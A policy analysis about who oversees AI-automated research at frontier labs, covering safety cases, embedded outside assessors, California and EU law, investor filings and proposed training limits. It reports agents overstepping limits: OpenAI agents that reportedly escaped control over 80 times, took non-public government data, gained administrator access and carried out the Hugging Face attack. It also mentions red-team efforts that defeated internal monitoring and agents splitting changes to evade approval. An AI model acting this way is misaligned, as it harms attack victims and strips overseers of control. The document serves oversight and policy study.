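Three proposals address who should apply safety rules to automated research. Clymer and colleagues wrote recommendations after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and government. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September 2026. In its share prospectus, Anthropic mentioned a possible policy change to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

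| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and control automated research (Clymer and colleagues) | The developer | How it trains and tests its models, and what its agents use computing power for | Measures in place before agents automate most research |
| Tell the government about new catastrophic risks (Clymer and colleagues) | The developer reports; the government responds | Tests and observations, including of internal models | "Rapidly" |
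| Safety documentation for training runs (OpenAI) | OpenAI, with possible review by its advisory group and oversight by a board committee | Safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour | Before a run continues |
| Preserve human control (Anthropic) | Still open | Still open | Still open |

### Understanding as a duty

In their first and most demanding recommendation, Clymer and colleagues say developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their models and how they establish that the models are safe, even once agents do most of the work. A manager who approves an AI-written summary would not meet this standard. But Clymer and colleagues give no test of whether someone understands enough. A company could test this by asking the person who signed off on a change to explain it to an independent expert without help from AI.

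Developers are supposed to meet this standard by the time AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. Anthropic may already have reached it. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's research would be about 38% slower without AI. Laying off half the staff would slow it by 50% if progress rose in proportion to staff numbers, but by only about 29% if staff and computing power mattered equally.

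This uncertainty has no direct consequences, because Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as nonbinding communication tools. Their second threshold concerns agents that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help. By then, developers should be able to warn their governments rapidly and stop anyone, including an AI system, from stealing their critical software. Clymer and colleagues add that a government may need new legal powers to act on such a warning in time.

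### Safety cases for training runs

Google DeepMind's framework requires structured arguments called safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to AI, including its development, so a company should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

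OpenAI's proposal has the advantage of covering research before a model is finished. It would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. For now, OpenAI could meet its own requirement with documentation that falls short of a convincing argument that the run is safe.

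By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Several people therefore have a chance to object, but all of them belong to OpenAI or the foundation. The arrangement would be stronger if the advisory group had to review every large run and approve it before it could continue.

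OpenAI did roughly this when it held back its largest reinforcement-learning run in August. It wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and it kept the run on hold in the meantime, so a slow review did not lead to automatic approval. But outsiders could not check a standard like "more evidence" unless OpenAI said before the next run which results would be good enough.

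thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. A lot depends on who writes the documentation. If agents draft the safety case and other agents check it, the person at the end may approve a well-written argument without being able to tell whether it is true.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing a series of shared capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

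### Which decisions should need a person?

Anthropic has not settled what preserving human control would involve. In its filing, the company said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight. One obvious rule would be to require human approval for certain research decisions.

Anthropic should apply such a rule without waiting for a sign of acceleration. It admitted in the same filing that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. A rule tied to the type of decision would apply at any pace of research. It could cover decisions to start a large training run, change what a model is rewarded for, weaken a safety test, or give agents access to new systems.

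The list would have to be short. If 20 decisions a month needed approval, a panel could spend most of a working day on each. If 2,000 did, the panel would have about five minutes for each and would probably start approving them without comment, as the reviewers at the software firm did. The company would also need to prevent agents from splitting a large change into small ones that did not need approval.

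Chan and colleagues propose measures that would help show whether people kept control in practice. Companies could record their AI systems' permissions, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how researchers spend their time. If the time researchers spent on each approval fell from hours to minutes while the approval rule stayed the same, the company would know it needed more reviewers or slower research.

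Some decisions may be too important for the company's staff to make alone. According to Business Today, OpenAI says the decision to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement should depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The company would then need outside approval, but OpenAI's statement does not make any specific public body responsible for giving it.

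## Can outside testers keep up with AI-accelerated research?

Outside testers are only partly keeping up. They see much more of the companies' internal research than they did two years ago, and researchers from METR now work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. But the companies still choose their assessors, the teams are small for the amount of material, and their findings often appear months after the events they describe. There is also no sign that any outside tester can stop a training run.

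### From testing a model to examining a company

The first outside tests were informal. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should call this work an audit. It had signed nondisclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access it needed, and nobody formally expected its results to influence whether a company deployed a model.

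Testing before release then became more regular. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders check whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, help plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, among other things. Developers still decided when to bring in outside testers and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

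Automated research exposed two weaknesses in this approach. First, testing before release happens after a model has started work inside the company, as METR had warned in January 2025. Second, much of the evidence about automated research has to come from the company's records and staff. Outsiders with access only to the model can measure how well it writes code, but not how many copies the company runs, what they are allowed to change, how well the company monitors them or how fast its research is moving.

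Two METR reviews from October 2025 illustrate the older and newer approaches. In the first, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether an attacker could retrain the gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI set the narrow scope and had the right to approve METR's public post. In the second, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, obtained further non-public evidence, and commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions, which it found justified on balance. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) then set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals.

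### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* put this plan into practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

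METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could leave silently before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

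Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is good practice. Letting companies withdraw silently is a bigger problem, because readers cannot know whether another company joined and then left when the findings looked bad. A series of reports on these terms could cover mostly the companies with the least to hide.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a company and have access to its internal models, data and staff. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

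The companies worried that assessors might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the assessors work, and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

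Anthropic's terms in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Access | Staff and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
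| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people; duration unclear | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | More limited | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
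| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Unclear | Unclear |
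| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

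METR does not accept payment for its work and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies do give it access to their models and to tokens, the units they use to measure and bill usage. It is unclear whether the other assessors are paid.

It is also unclear who can end any of these agreements early. If a company can end one at any time, an assessor may hesitate to publish a damaging finding while the agreement is still in force. A fixed term, or several months' notice of termination with a public explanation, would reduce that pressure.

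### Does OpenAI's version meet its promise?

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. METR's six researchers have Anthropic laptops and office space, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

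OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. thezvi points out that the agreements are short pilots, that assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and that no assessment checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which employees the team can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms are based on the published terms.

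OpenAI argues, with some justification, that there are no standard rules for embedded assessment yet and that different questions require different access. METR will examine a training run, the kind of work that pre-release tests used to miss, and can set its own priorities within that run. Six people may also learn more from one well-documented run than from an unfocused look at the whole company. But OpenAI chose the run, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about the rest of its research.

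The rule on interviews at OpenAI could also cause problems. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but interviews are most valuable when the documents are missing or wrong, which is also when independent confirmation will be hardest to find.

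Goodfire is more like a supplier, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but its agreement gives the public much less of an outside check than the other three do.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows what outside testers can achieve with good access and how little of what they learn may reach the public. The study, which took about 11 weeks, was separate from the embedded agreement and started earlier.

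METR got most of the data it asked for. According to thezvi, who reproduces METR's description, the data included records attributing progress to particular employees and internal documents about research AI had done autonomously. METR's interviews with staff excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

METR also depended on Anthropic's help to make sense of the data. It worked most closely with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. They met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. An outsider could hardly have understood the records in 11 weeks without this help, but relying on it also gave Anthropic some influence over which explanations METR considered.

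Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence from METR's 100-page report. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that its findings relied on material Anthropic had redacted.

Anthropic's reason, that the details could help rivals go faster, is serious because faster rivals would worsen the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing the details, and outsiders cannot tell how much each concern contributed to a given redaction.

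The obvious objection is that the public now has to trust METR. METR acknowledges in its public report (available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that people must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for a question this important. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This strengthens the objection, because a second team might have reached a different conclusion from such ambiguous evidence.

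Anthropic could let others check METR's work without publishing everything. A second assessor could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also set a date for lifting each redaction. When research moves quickly, a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the old evidence would at least let readers check whether METR had judged it well.

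### Access by invitation

So far, the companies have given outsiders more access as AI has sped up research. In its early work, METR could disclose nothing. In October 2025 it needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and a year later Anthropic could no longer veto its findings.

However, each improvement has depended on a company's agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without common standards, companies can use their control over access to influence what assessors report, according to The Indian Express. A company can also decline to take part. xAI, for example, was not among the four companies in METR's pilot.

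The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how this affects the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The team received a more complete set of transcripts only on its third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. It stood by its findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave it. But it also said that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

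More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for assessors: control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Faster research makes these conditions more important, but also harder to secure because it makes a company's methods more valuable to its rivals.

### Can six people examine a frontier company?

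Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, whereas large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

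A rough calculation supports him. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system sent about 50 high-priority cases to people each week. If each case took half a day to investigate properly, the work would occupy five of METR's six researchers full-time. They could instead examine a random sample, which would be enough to estimate how often Anthropic handles such cases badly but could easily miss a single serious one.

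Small teams do better with a narrow question. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, finishing in March, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's October summary. These results fit Krell's view that a few auditors will find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but the results don't show whether the other areas are sound.

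Some important models get no such examination. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence on the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, even though the company's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. SecureBio was reviewing the August risk report, but reviews of periodic reports can easily miss a model released between them.

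Assessors can use AI to read more. Wijk and his colleagues had so much material from the Hugging Face attack that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. More capable models should improve the analysis, though it would be better for METR to examine Anthropic with another company's model than with Claude.

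### How old are the findings?

Periodic reviews avoid the rush before a release, but they can be out of date when they appear.

| METR's publication | What it describes | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies up to 16 March 2026 | May 2026 | About two months |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, section on automated research | The company's case in February | 8 May | About ten weeks or more |
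| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, section on misalignment | The company on 15 July | 20 October | 14 weeks |
| Review of the same report, section on automated research | The company on 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed | Data collected up to 29 October | 5 November | One week |

The last row shows that long delays are avoidable. METR published within a week of finishing its work, although the full report was long and Anthropic redacted a lot of it. Researchers already inside a company can start their analysis as events happen, instead of waiting for the company to write a report for them to review.

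Anthropic kept finishing new models even during the fast study. A conclusion about the overall pace of research can still hold because it depends on a trend, but a conclusion that a particular model is safe to use may not help much if the company has already moved on to its successor.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI will face the same problem. If OpenAI's research has sped up as much as Anthropic's, the company will make more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months. Apollo could publish short interim findings instead of saving everything for its two reports. The companies could also accept a deadline for requesting redactions, such as seven days, after which the assessor may publish. METR asked developers in October to allow timely publication, but a specific deadline would be easier to enforce.

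### What can assessors do about a problem?

Assessors can warn the company and, within the limits of their agreements, the public. METR's findings probably influenced Anthropic's threshold declaration in November. But none of the announced terms requires a company to delay a training run or stop using a model because an assessor objects. This is another difference from banking, where regulators can order a bank to change what it does and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

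People inside a company may have the power to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that there had been no resistance. The details are not public, but the cases suggest that a delay is practical when someone has clear authority to ask for one.

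Giving outside assessors a full veto would make a company less willing to invite them, since they could shut down its research, and would make a small team responsible for decisions worth billions of dollars. The right to delay a decision briefly would be easier to accept. OpenAI's assessors could take urgent concerns directly to Kolter's committee, which could then hold a model back.

METR could test a new Anthropic model during the 14 days before the model starts capability research. Six people would have about 60 working days in total, enough for a focused check of the model's behaviour and permissions. If they found a serious problem, the wait could continue until Anthropic had answered them in writing.

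### What more money would fix

More money would help most with capacity. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If an embedded researcher costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, a team of six at each of the four companies in the pilot would cost $12 million a year. METR can probably afford that already. Teams of 60 would cost $120 million a year, so examining the companies much more thoroughly would require new funding. It would also require people with the right skills, whom the AI companies are trying to hire at far higher salaries.

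More funding would also shorten some delays, because a larger team could analyse different parts of the evidence in parallel. It would do little to reduce the time a company takes to hand over data or decide on redactions.

Better security might make companies slightly more willing to share. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company with valuable secrets will notice such incidents. Even with perfect security and hundreds of staff, METR could not enter a company uninvited or stop a training run unless the companies or lawmakers gave it the authority to do so.

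## Do laws and public filings make commitments last?

Laws and public filings make it harder for a company to drop a safety commitment secretly, but mostly do not stop it from replacing the commitment with a weaker one. California requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks, but developers can rewrite those frameworks without anyone's permission. Investors and courts can penalise misleading statements and careless testing, though usually afterwards. In November 2026, Amodei proposed going further by giving government the power to block training itself.

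### What the laws require

| Instrument | Main duty | Does it reach internal research? | Can a company weaken its own framework? | Who enforces it? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, if the research could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines it | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days | The state's attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
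| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | Much as in California | The state's attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Disputed for models that a company never sells | Yes, but the duties in the Act still apply | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
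| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Depends on the controls | Yes | Nobody has legal power to | 29 September 2026 |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. One is how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Another is how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

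The law therefore covers research that the companies' 2023 promises about testing before release did not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. The public cannot see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

SB 53 does not count automated research as a catastrophic risk in itself, so a company has to address the speed of its research only if that speed makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

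SB 53 gives extra whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A researcher who noticed agents skipping a review might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's final text closely follows California's, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News. The bill that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

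Illinois's SB 315, another transparency law, adds independent audits from 2028. Auditors could find out whether a company had followed its framework, which the public otherwise learns only from an admission, a leak or an investigation. But a company with a very weak framework could still pass. The audits also start late, given that research is speeding up. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make what used to be about two years of progress between December 2026 and the start of 2028.

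### Norland rewrites its rule

Suppose the invented company Norland is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its published framework now requires the safety panel to approve each new model before that model does any AI research. Norland has a new model every week, but each review takes three weeks, so the panel is holding up research.

If Norland starts using models without approval, it breaks the law by not following its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a court treated each week's model as a separate violation, a year of unapproved use could cost Norland $52 million.

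Norland could much more easily change the rule itself. On 1 March it changes "must approve" to "may review" and puts its newest model to work the same day. It then has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and by that deadline four more models have started doing research. No official has to accept the justification, and the law does not require the new rule to be as strong as the old one. The attorney general could argue that the old rule applied until Norland published the new one, but the 30-day allowance suggests otherwise.

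Norland might deny that it has to publish. The duty covers only a "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. Norland could call its change a clarification, and the attorney general would have to notice the change and disagree.

Under SB 53, Norland can openly adopt the weaker rule, but it cannot remove the whole subject of internal use from its framework. It also cannot keep telling the public that the panel approves every model, because the law penalises materially false or misleading statements unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

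A company can also keep its stricter rules out of the legal framework from the start. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and separate from its compliance framework for SB 53. Its page about voluntary commitments lists automated research under that policy and describes the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic could therefore probably weaken its automated-research threshold without changing the document that SB 53 protects, although the compliance framework would still cover a research agent that sabotaged its work.

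thezvi criticises Anthropic for writing one framework for the law and another "for real", and expects companies to treat future reporting duties the same way. There is a reasonable argument for two documents, because a company that could face penalties over every ambition might publish fewer of them. But the public then has to check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly", which is a fair description of the law's effect. When Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, it published a long explanation, which is roughly what SB 53 requires of a company that weakens its rules.

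### Does European law cover a model that is never sold?

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties and depends less on what companies choose to promise. According to Business Standard, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks", meaning the most capable ones, must assess and reduce those risks, test the models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that weakened its framework would still have these duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

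The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to comply with the Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give the AI Office each new version within five business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

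It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Its duties apply to developers that place a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, Anthropic could use a model it has not placed on that market to write training code in California without European obligations for that model.

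The opposite reading relies on a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's legal rules. The recital excludes purely internal uses only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model that designs the training of a product sold in Europe is arguably essential to that product.

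The second reading addresses the danger better, but the legal text supports the first more firmly, because a recital can guide interpretation but does not create a duty by itself. Europe's courts have not settled the question. Until they do, the Act gives the AI Office more influence over a research model that a company eventually sells than over one it keeps in-house to build the model's successors.

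### What companies tell investors

Anthropic's share sale produced a public record of its research speed that changed faster than its safety pages. Zinner compares three versions of the same warning. On 26 October, Anthropic said it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it said it had met its automated-research threshold and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

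A prospectus carries legal risks that a blog post usually does not. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. American courts have also allowed claims over warnings that something "may" happen when it already has. Anthropic's correction of 2 November is the kind of change this rule encourages.

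The size of a claim depends on the share price, though, not on the danger. Parekh reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they traded at $98.85 after its announcements on 30 November. At that price, an original buyer who still held the shares would have no loss to recover under the 1933 Act, even if the prospectus had been misleading. If the price later fell to $60, the buyer could claim up to $23 a share. People who own no shares could not use this law, even if an unsafe model harmed them.

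As a listed company, Anthropic must publish regular financial reports, so investors will keep receiving updates on serious risks. But American law gives companies more protection for forecasts in these reports than in the documents for an initial public offering. This matters because Anthropic based its threshold decision partly on models it expected to build. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which models these are, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects that acceleration.

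Investor law also sets no minimum safety standard. Norland could tell shareholders that its panel no longer approves research models and that this increases the risk of an accident. The disclosure would help outsiders, but it would also be enough to comply with the law.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI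 over hacking risks* (2026).

California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents took non-public data from Australian government websites and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

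OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is using two general laws that are much older than modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. Public nuisance law covers things that harm or endanger a community or a large number of people. Neither requires OpenAI to have released a model, so a court could apply either law to careless testing inside the company.

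These laws may also cover incidents that SB 53's reporting duty misses. The duty mostly applies when a model causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that only exposes another company's data may not qualify.

The state is seeking small fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, would matter most for automated research because OpenAI could not amend it the way it can amend its own framework.

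A court case can take much longer than a model generation, though. California's public-nuisance case over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can order temporary measures much sooner, but lawsuits of this kind need evidence of harm or danger. The Hugging Face attack had an obvious victim, but if a research agent passed a hidden flaw to the next model, the harm might not appear for years, and people might never trace it back to the agent.

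### Amodei's plan for a legal speed limit

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared powerful AI models to aircraft and argued that a government should be able to block a model's release if independent tests found unacceptable risks. Anthropic's legislative proposal from the same month listed automated research as one of four dangers to test for. In his second pacing essay, on 30 November, Amodei extended his proposal to let governments block training and internal use as well.

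For automated research, this is the most important change in his position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main parts of the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded assessors would check whether safeguards worked as described. The government could use a defined administrative process to stop training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.

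Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend it. Anthropic is testing the same idea with a voluntary 14-day wait, but a legally required wait would also bind its American rivals.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but finds it too short. His group estimates that a 60–90 day wait from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might release ten models internally, each 3% better than the last on some measure, and end up with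 one 34% better than where it started without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Lifland expects judgments about whether to block training to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgments than let companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

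### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposes measuring its average error:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

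A lower score means better predictions. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is standard, 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% for the correct token. Small changes in the score have coincided with large changes in what OpenAI's models can do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, in GPT-3.5 |
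| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, in GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major capabilities that nobody can yet specify |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to pass an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable. He expects that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of advances in the first stage of training, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

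A limit like this avoids some of the problems with Anthropic's threshold. It applies to a particular model, and nobody has to decide how much of the research AI did or which earlier pace to use for comparison. Developers can also estimate a model's score before a large training run by extrapolating from smaller ones, so they would have some warning before reaching the limit.

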